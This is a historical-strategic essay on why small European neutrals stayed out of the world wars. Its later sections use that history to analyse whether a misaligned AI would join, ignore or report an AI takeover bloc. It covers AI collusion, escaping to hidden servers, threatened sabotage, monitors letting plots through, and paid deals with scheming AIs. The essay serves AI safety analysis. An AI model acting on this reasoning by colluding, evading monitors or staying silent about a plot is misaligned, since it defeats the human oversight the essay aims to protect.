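The Dutch foreign minister, E. N. van Kleffens, replied in parliament on 25 January. The Evening Post's *Dutch Neutrality* (1940) reported him as saying that the nation firmly supported neutrality and would not be diverted by people who attacked the policy "in their own interests". He argued that the Netherlands owed it to Europe to stay neutral, because joining the war would greatly complicate the situation. He also said that League members had no moral or legal obligation to join, and promised to meet any attack with force.

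The press in other neutral countries was unfriendly too. One Brussels headline, quoted in the Auckland Star's *Churchill's Call to the Neutrals* (1940), called the speech a "strange reprimand to neutrals". The International Churchill Society's *Concerns about the French Allies* (2015) describes the reaction in Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Switzerland as often hostile.

Some British newspapers saw the neutrals' point of view. The Spectator (1940) thought it obvious that the neutrals could resist Germany if they combined, but said Churchill had invited an awkward question about how Britain and France had interpreted their own duty under the Covenant when China, Czechoslovakia and Albania were the victims. The Manchester Guardian, as quoted in *Britain Champion of Neutrals*, wrote that the Allies were fighting the neutrals' battle but that "in itself that does not help them". By contrast, the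 Daily Mail claimed that no neutral soldier in Europe was under arms out of fear of the Allies. But sixteen days after the broadcast, Allied leaders approved the plan to land troops at Narvik, in neutral Norway.

Churchill was right that the war would spread to more of the neutrals, but he was asking each of them to accept an immediate danger for a benefit that depended on what the others did.

### The model with five states

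The earlier model of one state's choice can be extended to five states to illustrate this problem, again with assumed numbers. The Allies' chance of winning without help is still 0.6, the loss from fighting is 0.2, a neutral's risk of attack is 0.3, and a spared neutral's chance of surviving a German victory is 0.5. Each of the five states now adds 0.06 to the Allies' chance by joining, so together they add 0.30.

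If *k* states join, the Allies win with probability *P* = 0.6 + 0.06*k*. A state that joins gets

*P* − 0.2,

and one that stays out gets

*P* + 0.35(1 − *P*) − 0.06.

The 0.35 is the chance of escaping attack multiplied by the chance of then surviving a German victory (0.7 × 0.5). The 0.06 is the expected loss from being attacked anyway (0.3 × 0.2).

| Number of other states that join | Value of joining | Value of staying out |
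|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

If all five states join, each gets 0.70, slightly more than the 0.68 each gets if none does. But each state does best if it alone stays out, which gives it about 0.84 and the other four only 0.64 each. Every state does better by staying out whatever the others do, so none joins, even though all five would be slightly better off if they all did.

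In principle, a treaty could solve this if each state promised to join only when all the others did. Each would then be choosing between 0.70 and 0.68. But any doubt about the others would outweigh such a small gain, and Germany could attack while the states were still negotiating.

The result also depends on the five being fairly strong. Joining together beats staying out together only if they add more than 0.28 to the Allies' chance of winning. If they add 0.20, each gets 0.60 when all five join, which is worse than if all five stay out, even with a perfectly reliable treaty. The case for a coalition therefore depends on estimating how much the five would add, which no government in 1939 could have done with any confidence.

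A pact to defend only each other could have made war more likely for every member. Suppose five states each face a 30 per cent risk of attack, and the risks are independent. If all must fight whenever one is attacked, each state's chance of ending up at war rises to 83 per cent, unless the pact deters attackers. To keep that chance at 30 per cent, the pact would have to cut the risk of attack on each member to about 7 per cent.

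Neighbours' risks of war were not really independent, which makes a pact look better for some of them, though not equally for both partners. Suppose the Dutch put their own risk at 20 per cent and Belgium's at 60, and that Germany would attack the Netherlands only if it also attacked Belgium. A pact would leave Belgium's risk at 60 per cent and give it an ally, but it would triple the Dutch risk to 60 per cent, because the Dutch would have to fight whenever Belgium was attacked. This would explain why the Belgians kept asking for a pact and the Dutch kept refusing.

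### Free-riding and the other explanations

The five-state model treats the problem as free-riding, and some of the evidence fits. Norwegian leaders expected the British navy to protect their coast whether or not Norway helped the Allies. But ministers said they refused because of the danger to their own countries, not because they hoped others would do the fighting. That is weak evidence against free-riding, since few politicians would admit to it.

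The northern neutrals did not defend one another largely because they feared different enemies. Finland feared the Soviet Union, while Norway had to consider the Soviet Union, Germany and a British landing. Distance also mattered, since Germany lay between Switzerland and Norway and they could not have sent each other troops. Neither explanation applies to Belgium and the Netherlands, which had the same enemy and a common border.

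VoxEU stresses that the neutrals could not build armies able to resist a great power. This was true of each country alone and probably of all of them together, given how far apart they were. The argument is less convincing for Belgium and the Netherlands, which had about a million men between them and could expect French and British help within days. Closing the gap near Antwerp might have helped their defence considerably.

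Fear of provoking an attack has the best direct evidence. Gustaf V gave it as a reason for refusing to send troops to Finland, and the Soviet statement of 20 March shows that a powerful neighbour did object to a defensive pact. The Belgians used the same argument against admitting Allied troops.

The neutrals also distrusted Britain and France. At Munich in September 1938, the two powers agreed to let Germany take the border regions of Czechoslovakia, which was France's ally, and a year later they did little to help Poland while Germany conquered it. A small state could reasonably doubt that they would do more for it. But this distrust explains only why the neutrals would not join the Allies. If anything, it should have made them more interested in defending one another.

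The most common obstacle seems to have been that the neutrals did not think they were equally likely to be attacked. The state that felt more threatened wanted a pact, while the one that felt safer thought it would mostly add risk. Finland asked for Swedish troops when it was already at war, and Belgium asked for Dutch help because it expected to be invaded. The Dutch misjudged their own risk in 1939, but understandably, because Germany had invaded Belgium and not the Netherlands in 1914. In 1949 Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, which Germany had invaded, joined the new Atlantic alliance with the United States, while Sweden and Switzerland, which it had not invaded, stayed out.

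## How often neutrality worked, and compared with what

Switzerland, Sweden, Norway, the Netherlands and Belgium stayed out of the world wars in six cases out of ten. Europe's other neutrals did so in only five out of 24. Neutrality therefore failed more often than it worked, but small states with allies often did badly too.

### Counting the neutrals

The count covers independent European states with more than 100,000 people that were neutral, formally or in practice, when the great powers went to war on 1 August 1914 and 3 September 1939. It leaves out the great powers, including Italy in both wars and the Soviet Union in 1939. It also leaves out Albania, whose government collapsed in September 1914 and which Italy seized in April 1939.

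| State | 1914–18 | 1939–45 |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Stayed out | Germany invaded, April 1940 |
| Luxembourg | Germany invaded, August 1914 | Germany invaded, May 1940 |
| Spain | Stayed out | Stayed out, but sent volunteers to fight the Soviet Union |
| Portugal | Joined the Allies, March 1916 | Stayed out, but gave the Allies bases in the Azores |
| Ireland | Part of the United Kingdom | Stayed out |
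| Turkey (Ottoman Empire in 1914) | Joined Germany, October 1914 | Joined the Allies, February 1945 |
| Finland | Part of Russia | Soviet Union invaded, November 1939 |
| Estonia | Part of Russia | Soviet Union occupied it, June 1940 |
| Latvia | Part of Russia | Soviet Union occupied it, June 1940 |
| Lithuania | Part of Russia | Soviet Union occupied it, June 1940 |
| Greece | Joined the Allies, 1917 | Italy invaded, October 1940 |
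| Romania | Joined the Allies, August 1916 | Joined Germany, November 1940 |
| Bulgaria | Joined Germany, October 1915 | Joined Germany, March 1941 |
| Hungary | Part of Austria-Hungary | Joined Germany, November 1940 |
| Yugoslavia | Did not yet exist | Germany invaded, April 1941 |
| Iceland | Under Danish rule | Britain landed troops, May 1940 |

Adding the five states from the earlier sections gives these totals.

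| War | Neutrals | Stayed out | Invaded or occupied | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–18 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 1939–45 | 21 | 5 | 12 | 4 |
| Both | 34 | 11 | 14 | 9 |

Some of these cases are hard to classify. Allied troops landed in Greece in 1915, nearly two years before it entered the war. Yugoslavia signed a pact with Germany less than two weeks before Germany attacked it. Finland counts as invaded, but it joined the German attack on the Soviet Union in June 1941. VoxEU and Packard both list six successful neutrals in the Second World War because they include Turkey. Packard compares those six with the more than thirty independent states in Europe in 1939. This makes the success rate look even lower, but the total includes the states that were already fighting.

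Neutrality failed for different reasons in the two wars. In five of the seven failures in the first war, the government chose to join a side, mostly in the hope of gaining territory. In 12 of the 16 failures in the second, the country was invaded or occupied. Excluding states that chose to join, neutrals stayed out in six of eight cases in the first war and five of 17 in the second.

### Small states with an ally or a guarantee

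Judging neutrality means comparing it with what would have happened if the same states had formed alliances. We can't observe that, but the record of small and medium-sized states that did have a powerful ally is discouraging.

| State | Ally or guarantor | During the war | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia, 1914 | Russia | Overrun in late 1915 | Became the core of Yugoslavia |
| Montenegro, 1914 | Serbia and Russia | Overrun in January 1916 | Absorbed into Yugoslavia |
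| Portugal, 1916 | Britain | Not invaded in Europe | Independent |
| Romania, 1916 | The Allies | Mostly occupied by the end of 1916 | Independent and much larger |
| Poland, 1939 | France and Britain | Overrun in about five weeks | Restored under Soviet domination |
| Greece, 1940 | Britain | Held off Italy, then fell to Germany in 1941 | Independent |

Serbia lost perhaps a fifth of its people, though estimates vary widely, and Poland lost about a sixth. Few neutrals suffered anything comparable. But Poland's losses came far more from Nazi racial policy than from its alliances, and neutrality would hardly have protected a country that Hitler wanted for German settlement. Serbia had little choice either, since Austria-Hungary started the war by attacking it.

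The table lists prominent cases, not all of them. Greece also appears among the neutrals because it was neutral, with a British guarantee, until Italy attacked. Turkey signed a mutual aid pact with Britain and France in October 1939, but it escaped invasion by declining to fight. It relied on a clause that excused it from any action that might bring war with the Soviet Union.

The neutrals that later joined a side are perhaps a better comparison, because they had a choice. Foreign armies fought on or occupied the home territory of seven of the nine. The exceptions were Portugal, which joined in 1916, and Turkey, which joined in 1945. Romania, Bulgaria and Hungary joined Germany when it looked like the winner, and the Soviet army was in their capitals by early 1945. Neutrality had a low success rate in the second war, but most of these states had no safe alternative.

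### States did not choose neutrality at random

Safer states may find it easier to stay neutral, and states in danger have more reason to look for allies. If so, any difference between how neutral and allied states fared partly reflects how exposed they were to begin with.

Suppose there are ten exposed states and ten remote ones. An alliance cuts an exposed state's risk of invasion from 80 to 60 per cent and a remote state's from 20 to 10. Eight of the exposed states find an ally, but only two of the remote ones do. On average, five of the ten allied states are invaded, compared with 3.2 of the ten neutrals. Neutrality looks safer, even though an alliance makes any state safer.

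In a thesis on alliance networks, Huang finds a similar pattern in real data. Among states with at least one deep back-up treaty, those with stronger back-up alliances had a higher yearly risk of a militarised dispute, by roughly 23 per cent for a typical difference in his measure. He attributes 88 per cent of that effect to entrenched rivalries, which suggests the alliances were mostly a sign of danger.

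The successful neutrals of the Second World War also had unusual circumstances. The Pyrenees shielded Spain and Portugal, and Britain shielded Ireland. Packard thinks Spain came closer than any other neutral to fighting for Germany. Franco owed Hitler and Mussolini for their help in the civil war, but that war had left Spain too weak to fight another, so he kept promising to join "eventually". Portugal's leader, António Salazar, encouraged him to delay because he expected Portugal to be dragged in if Spain entered.

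Ireland's main danger came from Britain. In 1938 Britain gave up its naval bases at three Irish ports, assuming that it could lease them back in a war. Éamon de Valera, the Irish prime minister, refused when war came, because he thought a lease would lead Germany to treat the whole island as an enemy. Packard argues that the partition of Ireland, which de Valera bitterly opposed, protected its neutrality. Britain could guard its northern shipping routes from bases in Northern Ireland, and without them it might well have occupied the south. A country that refused such a request could not expect the same result if there were no substitute bases nearby.

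Selection can also make neutrality look less effective than it was. Belgium lay on the best route between Germany and France, which made war more likely and an alliance more controversial at home. Nobody knows whether cases like Belgium outweigh the remote neutrals, so the overall bias could be in either direction.

### A few decisions determined many of the outcomes

The 14 invasions and occupations resulted from about seven decisions. One German war plan covered Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914. In 1940 a single German operation took Denmark and Norway, and another took Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Finland and the three Baltic states were in the zone that Germany conceded to the Soviet Union in secret agreements in 1939. The other three were Italy's attack on Greece, Germany's attack on Yugoslavia, and the British landing in Iceland, which followed the German occupation of Denmark.

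If each of the 21 neutrals in the second war had been an independent test, five successes would be compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 45 per cent. The cases were linked, so the real uncertainty is greater. If the French army had held at Sedan in May 1940, Italy might have stayed out for longer, the war might never have reached the Balkans, and the same policies could have produced several more successes. In 1914, Moltke's change to the German plan was enough to make the Netherlands a success rather than a failure.

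The twelve invasions happened mostly because Germany and the Soviet Union each decided to expand in 1939–41 and nobody nearby could stop them, so they don't count as twelve separate pieces of evidence against neutrality.

### Survival depended on who won

Belligerents invaded or occupied neutrals in 14 cases, counting Belgium and Luxembourg once for each war. In 11 of these, the country was independent when the war ended or soon after. Finland and Iceland had never lost their governments. The other nine regained their independence mainly because Germany lost, although Yugoslavia's partisans did much of the fighting there. The three Baltic states did not regain theirs, because the Soviet Union was on the winning side.

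Survival therefore partly measures free-riding, although the occupied states did contribute once they were in the war. Norway's government in exile, for instance, made the country's large merchant fleet available to the Allies.

The great powers also waited to fight. Packard points out that the two strongest victors, the United States and the Soviet Union, had been the most vocal about their neutrality in 1939. The Soviet Union spent the next two years taking territory from its neighbours, and neither country fought Germany until Germany or its ally Japan had attacked it. If Hitler had left both alone, many of the occupied neutrals might never have regained their independence. Small states that relied on others to win were therefore relying on governments that also preferred to let others fight.

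### Fazal on which states disappear

Two wars are a small sample, and studying more cases can help. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, studied when states lose their independence. She argues that "buffer states", which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable because each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer and gain an advantage, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

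Fazal tested this with event history analysis, which follows states over time and estimates what raises or lowers their risk of disappearing. After controlling for power and alliances, she found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die, while a state's power was only weakly related to its survival. Violent state death, meaning conquest or occupation, almost stopped after 1945.

Knowt's *State Death in the International System* is an unsigned set of study notes on Fazal's article, so its numbers deserve some caution. According to the notes, 50 of the 202 states in a sample beginning in 1816 died, 35 of them violently. Being a buffer multiplied the yearly risk of violent death by about 2.4, and alliances had no clear effect. The result for buffers held when Fazal excluded the state deaths of the Second World War, so it does not depend only on Hitler's decisions.

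A multiplier of 2.4 can matter a great deal over time. If a state's risk of violent death were 0.5 per cent a year, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of dying this way within 50 years. At 1.2 per cent a year, the chance would be about 45 per cent.

According to the notes, Fazal counts a prolonged occupation as the death of a state, even if the state is later restored. By that standard the Netherlands died in 1940, although it was independent again five years later. Her results are therefore better evidence about the risk of occupation than about whether a country still exists after the war.

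The main implication for a small neutral state is that its location may matter more than its policy. The rivalry around it can also change, as it did for Switzerland when France fell. States in dangerous places tend to arm more heavily, which can hide any protection their armies provide, so the weak effect of power does not mean that the Swiss army was useless.

Other researchers disagree about whether states die because they are buffers or because they are in territorial disputes. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) finds that being in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. Lemke's *How States Die* uses a wider definition of a state. His chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) compares the two explanations and finds strong support for being a buffer and none for territorial disputes. It also finds that buffers lose wars more often,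 which helps explain why they die.

The European neutrals of 1939 include cases that support each side. The Soviet Union wanted Finnish land near Leningrad, so its war with Finland fits the territorial-dispute explanation well. Germany attacked Norway and the Netherlands in 1940 because it wanted their coasts and airfields for its war with Britain. It had no territorial dispute with either country that would explain the attacks, so these cases are much closer to what Fazal describes.

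### Siverson and Starr on how wars spread

Fazal studies which states disappear, whereas Siverson and Starr study which states are drawn into wars. In *Opportunity, willingness, and the diffusion of war* (1990), they treat a shared border as a sign of opportunity and an alliance as a sign of willingness. Using data for 1816–1965, they compared a baseline group with states at peace that had a neighbour at war, an ally at war, or both. Having a warring neighbour or ally substantially raised a state's probability of being drawn in, and having both raised it most. Their book, *The Diffusion of War*, also examines how quickly states join wars. A later article, *Geographic proximity and third-party joiners in militarized interstate disputes*, adds that states are more likely to join conflicts fought close to their territory.

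A small neutral state can't change its borders, but it can refuse an alliance. Siverson and Starr's findings support the Belgian fear in 1936 that obligations to France could bring Belgium into a war over Czechoslovakia or Poland, but they don't show that refusing alliances made Belgium safer overall. Siverson and Starr study what happens once a war has begun, so they don't count wars that alliances prevented. States may also ally with neighbours whose wars they expect to join anyway.

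The Peace Science Digest, published by the War Prevention Initiative, summarizes later research on wars with more than two participants. Alliances that predated the war were present in 91 per cent of these wars, compared with 58 per cent of wars between two states. Only 60 per cent of the participants shared a border with another participant. The summary adds that every participant in the Second World War had at least one alliance before it joined. This is hard to reconcile with Norway, which had no military ally when Germany invaded, so the underlying study may count alliances or participants differently. To choose a policy, a government would need to know how often states with alliances end up at war compared with similar states without them, which these figures don't measure.

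The course text *Alliances and War* addresses a similar question. It uses yearly data on pairs of states to test whether alliances deter attacks, provoke them or make their members more aggressive. It finds no significant relationship, but opposite effects could cancel out in the average, since an alliance might deter some attackers and provoke others.

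## Would a misaligned AI join, sit out or warn humans?

A misaligned AI that learned of a plan by other AIs to take control from humans could join them, sit out and help neither side, or warn the humans. The neutral states had little reason to warn anyone, because everyone knew in September 1939 that Germany was at war. A warning about the AIs could matter more, because they would probably depend on secrecy until they were ready to act.

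### Why AIs might unite

The main reason to expect a bloc is that AIs might bargain with each other much more easily than with humans. Very capable AIs might reason so similarly that each could work out, without communicating, what the others would agree to. They might read each other's code to check that a promise was sincere. They might also build a joint successor that served all their aims in agreed proportions, and give it their resources. Humans who had failed to align their AIs could hardly take part in such arrangements, because they would have no way to check an AI's real aims.

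AIs could also gain an advantage by communicating faster than humans. Suppose a developer offers one AI a reward for exposing another. Before the developer returns for an answer, the two AIs may have exchanged thousands of messages, and the second may have made the first a better offer. Human controls may not prevent this, since AI agents have already communicated in ways their developers had not approved, as OpenAI's did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

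People who expect AIs to unite sometimes compare them to the European colonial powers. These powers fought many wars against each other, yet at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 they agreed on rules for claiming African land without any African government taking part. In 1900 Britain, France, Germany and Russia all sent troops to put down the Boxer Uprising in China. Fourteen years later, Germany was at war with the other three. Rivalry between strong parties does not protect a weaker one if they can still make deals at its expense.

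The comparison has limits. The colonial powers had their own armies, ships and telegraph lines, but today's AIs run on computers and networks that humans own. The powers also sometimes preferred to leave a weak country alone. Siam, now Thailand, kept its independence partly because Britain and France wanted a buffer between their colonies. And the Berlin Conference gives a weak AI little reason for reassurance, because the weak AI may be part of what the stronger AIs divide.

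*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book about AI risk, instead compares humans overseeing AIs to a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children offer a chest of treasure to anyone who informs on a plot, which works only until the sociopaths can take the chest for themselves. Misaligned AIs would be most tempted to seize power just before AIs finished helping humans build an aligned superintelligence, because they would never get another chance.

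This argument is strong for AIs that could easily defeat humans. An AI that might well fail has to weigh a share of the chest against the reward for informing, and its choice depends on its odds of success and the size of the reward.

### Why a bloc might not form or last

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the engineer Eric Drexler claims that humans can "readily" avoid collusion among superintelligent question-answering systems. He argues that it gets harder for the systems to collude successfully as they become more diverse in their knowledge, abilities and roles.

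A plot is harder to keep secret when more AIs know about it and they decide independently whether to report it. If each AI that hears of a plot has an independent 10 per cent chance of reporting it, the plot stays secret 81 per cent of the time with two AIs and 12 per cent of the time with 20. But if all 20 are copies of one model and always make the same choice, it stays secret 90 per cent of the time. Drexler's proposal therefore seems more promising for a large, varied group of systems with narrow tasks than for two powerful agents checking each other. It also requires developers to keep the systems varied and limit their contact, which may be inconvenient for a company that wants its agents to work together.

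Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is mainly about bargains between AIs and humans, but some of his reasons for doubting them also apply to bargains among AIs. He starts from a standard model in which two sides dispute something worth 1 and war would destroy part of it. If war would destroy 0.2 and each side has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each. Both would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4.

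War can still happen if the two sides disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each demands a share of at least 0.56, and no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between AIs and humans because AI abilities are hard to measure and there has never been a war between them to learn from.

A change in power can also ruin a bargain. If AIs keep improving, humans have little reason to expect them to honour today's terms once they are strong enough to demand better ones. An off-switch is especially hard to negotiate over, because an AI that accepts one is weaker in every later negotiation.

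The members of a victorious bloc would face much the same problem. They would have to divide what they had won, and the member improving fastest could later take everything. A weak AI might therefore help a partner that went on to destroy it, a danger that small states also faced when they joined a stronger neighbour. AIs would avoid this if they could verify each other's promises, but at present nobody can reliably read a model's aims from its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

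In a draft paper, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one dominant AI or several will shape the future. They expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to have a motive to attack every potential rival as soon as it can. In their model it succeeds if

*attack time* < *lag* + *defence time*,

where the lag is how far the second AI is behind the first. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the second AI is 15 days behind, and it needs 3 days to build a defence. It is safe by day 18, and both AIs survive. If the lag is 60 days and an attack takes only 6, the first AI wins before the second is even ready to defend itself. They think it fairly likely that the lag will be longer than the time needed to prepare an attack.

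They also suggest that humans would be safer with several AIs than with one. If one AI in ten were aligned, humans would have some allies. Even without many aligned AIs, humans might keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do. A misaligned AI that wants to recruit others also cannot easily tell which of them would report it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A bloc has a 0.30 chance of defeating humans, or 0.32 if one particular AI joins. Joining gives that AI a payoff of 1 if the bloc wins and 0 if it loses. Sitting out gives it 0.5 if the bloc wins and *H* if humans win, where *H* is the value of whatever humans then leave or grant it.

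Joining is therefore worth 0.32. Sitting out is worth

0.30 × 0.5 + 0.70 × *H* = 0.15 + 0.70*H*.

If humans believe the AI's warning, the bloc's chance of winning falls to 0.05. The AI gets 0.4 if humans win and nothing otherwise, so the warning is worth 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38.

| Choice | Assumption | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Join | None | 0.32 |
| Sit out | *H* is 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Sit out | *H* is 0.3 | 0.36 |
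| Warn | Humans believe the warning | 0.38 |
| Warn | Humans ignore the warning but still pay if they win | 0.28 |

Sitting out is better than joining if *H* is above about 0.24. Below that, the AI expects so little from a human victory that joining the bloc is worth the risk.

The AI's own effect on the result hardly matters here. If humans would leave it nothing, joining is worth 0.17 more than sitting out. Of that, 0.02 comes from the bloc's better chance of winning and 0.15 from getting a member's share of a victory instead of a bystander's. In the earlier model of one state's choice, a neutral gave up only its small effect on the war. A misaligned AI that sits out also gives up a share of the winnings, so an ambitious one is closer to Italy's position in 1940 than to Norway's.

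Warning is attractive to the AI only if humans believe the warning and reward the AI for it. With the numbers above, warning beats joining only if the AI sees at least a 40 per cent chance that humans will believe it. If it is sure they will believe it but unsure they will reward it, the chance of a reward must be at least 84 per cent in its estimate.

If humans are generous enough that *H* rises above about 0.33, sitting out is worth more to an AI than warning, so an AI that has no wish to fight humans may still let a plot go ahead. To get a warning, humans would have to give noticeably more to AIs that warn them than to AIs that sit out.

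### Would the bloc spare those who sat out?

The bystander's value of 0.5 is probably the most doubtful number in the example. If the bloc left bystanders nothing, sitting out with *H* at 0.3 would be worth only 0.21, and joining would be clearly better. Sitting out is the better choice at that *H* only if a bystander expects at least 0.37 from a victorious bloc.

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives some reason to expect restraint. In its simple economic model, a superintelligence that wants resources would refrain from taking everything "under surprisingly weak conditions". Thompson draws on three ideas about how people have constrained powerful rulers and bandits. A ruler who competes with others for subjects has reason to treat them well, because they may leave. A ruler who takes a share of everything a country produces loses if the country becomes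 poorer. A bandit may gain more from regular trade on credit than from a single robbery.

Thompson is writing about humanity, but the same logic could apply to an AI that sat out if it had something the winners wanted and could not simply take, like the Swiss banking services that Germany used. However, a bloc that controlled the AI's hardware could copy its weights, retrain the copy to do the same work and keep everything it produced. The hardware would also be valuable, so the bloc would have a reason to erase the AI from it.

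A bloc might still spare bystanders because storing their weights would cost almost nothing, or because it had promised to and wanted other AIs to trust its promises. By Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument, however, an AI with a motive to disable every potential rival has no obvious reason to exempt those that stayed out. A weak AI with no prospect of becoming a rival would be safer than a strong one. But an AI could quickly become strong by getting more computing power, so its weakness would be less reassuring to the bloc than Luxembourg's was to larger states.

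### What a neutral state had that an AI lacks

In some ways a misaligned AI resembles a small neutral state. It may add little to either side's chance of winning, not know whom to trust, and suffer badly if it joins the losing side. But neutral states had territory, armies, goods to sell and a status that other governments recognised, while most AIs would have only something to sell.

An AI runs on hardware that others control. Its developer can switch it off or change its aims by retraining it, and so could a bloc that seized the data centre. An AI might copy itself to a hidden server, its equivalent of the Swiss Alpine redoubt, but humans would reasonably treat that as a hostile act. It has no army to deter an attack. It might be able to threaten sabotage, as the Swiss threatened to blow up their tunnels, but that would make it look dangerous to the side it wanted to reassure.

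AIs can do valuable work, and a developer loses income by shutting down a useful model, but it can usually train a replacement. *Making deals with early schemers*, a proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that an early misaligned AI should expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. The Netherlands could expect to survive a war if it stayed out, whereas an AI that does nothing wrong may still be replaced within a year, so by default *H* could be close to zero.

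AIs also have no equivalent of the Hague rules. Goldstein stresses that limits in war depend on focal points, features that both sides notice and expect each other to respect, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. When German troops crossed the Belgian frontier in 1914, everyone could see that they had broken a rule. An AI may have no cities, civilians or borders, so it is much harder to say where its neutrality begins and ends. Goldstein suggests giving AIs physical territory or letting them take part in democratic politics as citizens. This might create clearer limits, but it would also give a misaligned AI more power.

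*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* mentions the idea of a sanctuary for AIs that have escaped from their developers but would rather retire on an allowance than try to take over. Such a sanctuary would be a little like the internment of soldiers who crossed a neutral border.

The biggest difference between a small state and an AI is probably that one model can run as thousands of instances, some of which may belong to the bloc while others stay out. Norway could not be neutral in only some of its cities. If humans discovered that some instances had joined, they would probably distrust the rest too, however those had behaved.

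Copies might also solve the problem that kept the neutrals apart. In the earlier model with five states, each state did best if it stayed out while the others fought. Copies that reason identically cannot leave the fighting to each other, because they all make the same decision. If all the copies together would raise the bloc's chance from 0.30 to 0.60, and each cared as much about the others' gains as about its own, joining would be worth 0.60, compared with 0.36 for sitting out with *H* at 0.3. This is a better argument for expecting AIs to unite than anything in the history of small states. However, it applies mainly to instances of the same AI model, and even those may decide differently if they have different instructions or information.

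Silence also means something different for an AI than for a neutral state. In the worked example, an AI that knows of the plot and says nothing leaves the bloc's chance of success at 0.30, when a warning would have cut it to 0.05. Its silence thus adds 25 percentage points to the bloc's chance, while its membership adds only 2. The bloc would therefore have much more reason to bribe or threaten the AI into silence than to recruit it, and humans would have good reason not to regard that silence as neutral.

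This is especially true of an AI that humans have assigned to monitor other AIs. The bloc has to get past the monitor, much as the German army had to get through Belgium, so a monitor that ignores a plot is in effect letting the bloc through.

### Deals with misaligned AIs

If *H* is low by default, humans could try to raise it. Redwood Research proposes making deals with "early schemers", misaligned AIs that secretly work against their developers but have less than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI might admit that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research, or reveal security flaws and the signals that AIs use to collude. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that would spend it on the AI's behalf. AIs are not legal persons and cannot enforce a contract, so trustees would represent the AI's interests. Most of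 the money would stay in escrow until humans could check whether the AI had kept its side.

An early schemer might instead help a later, more powerful AI take over and hope to benefit. Redwood Research describes three ways this could work, and doubts all of them. The later AI might happen to share its aims, but developers can make this less likely by changing the training data. The later AI might reward its predecessor out of gratitude or calculation, but the two cannot agree on anything in advance because the later AI does not exist yet. Or the early AI might secretly shape its successor's aims, but it would then have to solve the alignment problem its developers had failed to solve, while being watched. Humans have a great advantage because they already exist and can negotiate openly.

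That advantage would help less against a bloc of AIs that exist at the same time, because they can make offers too and the AI would have to decide whose promises to believe.

Developers often place AIs in invented situations to see whether they will misbehave, so an AI may mistake a real offer for another test. The Transformer article *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports a suggestion that companies adopt formal honesty policies and mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag. Tests also make it riskier to join a bloc, because an invitation that seems to come from another AI may come from the developer. The British officers at Venlo fell for a similar trick, thinking they were going to meet opponents of Hitler.

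An AI that admits it is misaligned also takes a risk, even if humans pay it for doing so. Peter Salib, a law professor quoted by Transformer, says its developer may respond by modifying it or keeping it out of use, which would end its chance to pursue its aims through its work. An AI that warned humans about a bloc could therefore end up worse off than if it had stayed silent. Salib thinks AIs should be able to own property and make contracts, so that they can achieve some of their aims peacefully.

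Badly designed rewards could also encourage the behaviour humans want to prevent. If a developer pays $5,000 for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed, the AI may scheme to produce evidence it can sell. Similarly, a reward for exposing blocs could lead an AI to help set one up.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the people negotiating with the AI may have no authority to offer what it wants. A company cannot commit future generations to anything, and a government might object to private negotiations with an AI known to be dangerous. Deals may also make sense only for a very short time. One model may be weak enough for its developer to control without a deal, and the next strong enough to refuse any offer the developer could credibly make. The post therefore favours deals that both sides can complete and check soon, and it is more optimistic about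 trading for evidence of misalignment than for a promise not to take over.

At least one small experiment has used real money. Transformer reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of the AI company Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks instead of deceiving them. They offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the offer more than 75 per cent of the time, and they made the donation. But the money had no more effect than letting Claude take its objection to Fish, who works on model welfare. This suggests that a way to object can matter more than payment, at least for one fairly old model that was not choosing between humans and a bloc.

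*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving AIs harmless things that they seem to want, such as keeping a public voice or staying in use. In the worked example, this would raise *H* directly. The post accepts that this would not work indefinitely, because AIs with unintended aims would still probably take control once they were vastly more powerful than humans. *A taxonomy of barriers* notes that developers who satisfy such AIs unconditionally have less left to bargain with, the same drawback that a high *H* had in the example.

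### AIs that avoid risk

A payment works better if the AI strongly prefers a modest, certain reward to a gamble on a huge one. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to have this preference.

Consider a misaligned AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe. Humans would have to offer it more than half the universe to stop it from trying. Forethought instead suggests aiming for a preference in which a payment of *w* dollars is worth

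1 − *e*^(−0.01*w*).

The AI's utility rises quickly for small amounts of money and then levels off just below 1, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to it than a few hundred dollars. Suppose the AI gives a rebellion a 50 per cent chance of success and thinks it 51 per cent likely that humans will keep a promise to pay. A payment of about $394, which has a utility of 0.9806, is then enough to make it cooperate, because 0.51 × 0.9806 is slightly more than 0.50. Spread over time, this comes to about ten cents a day.

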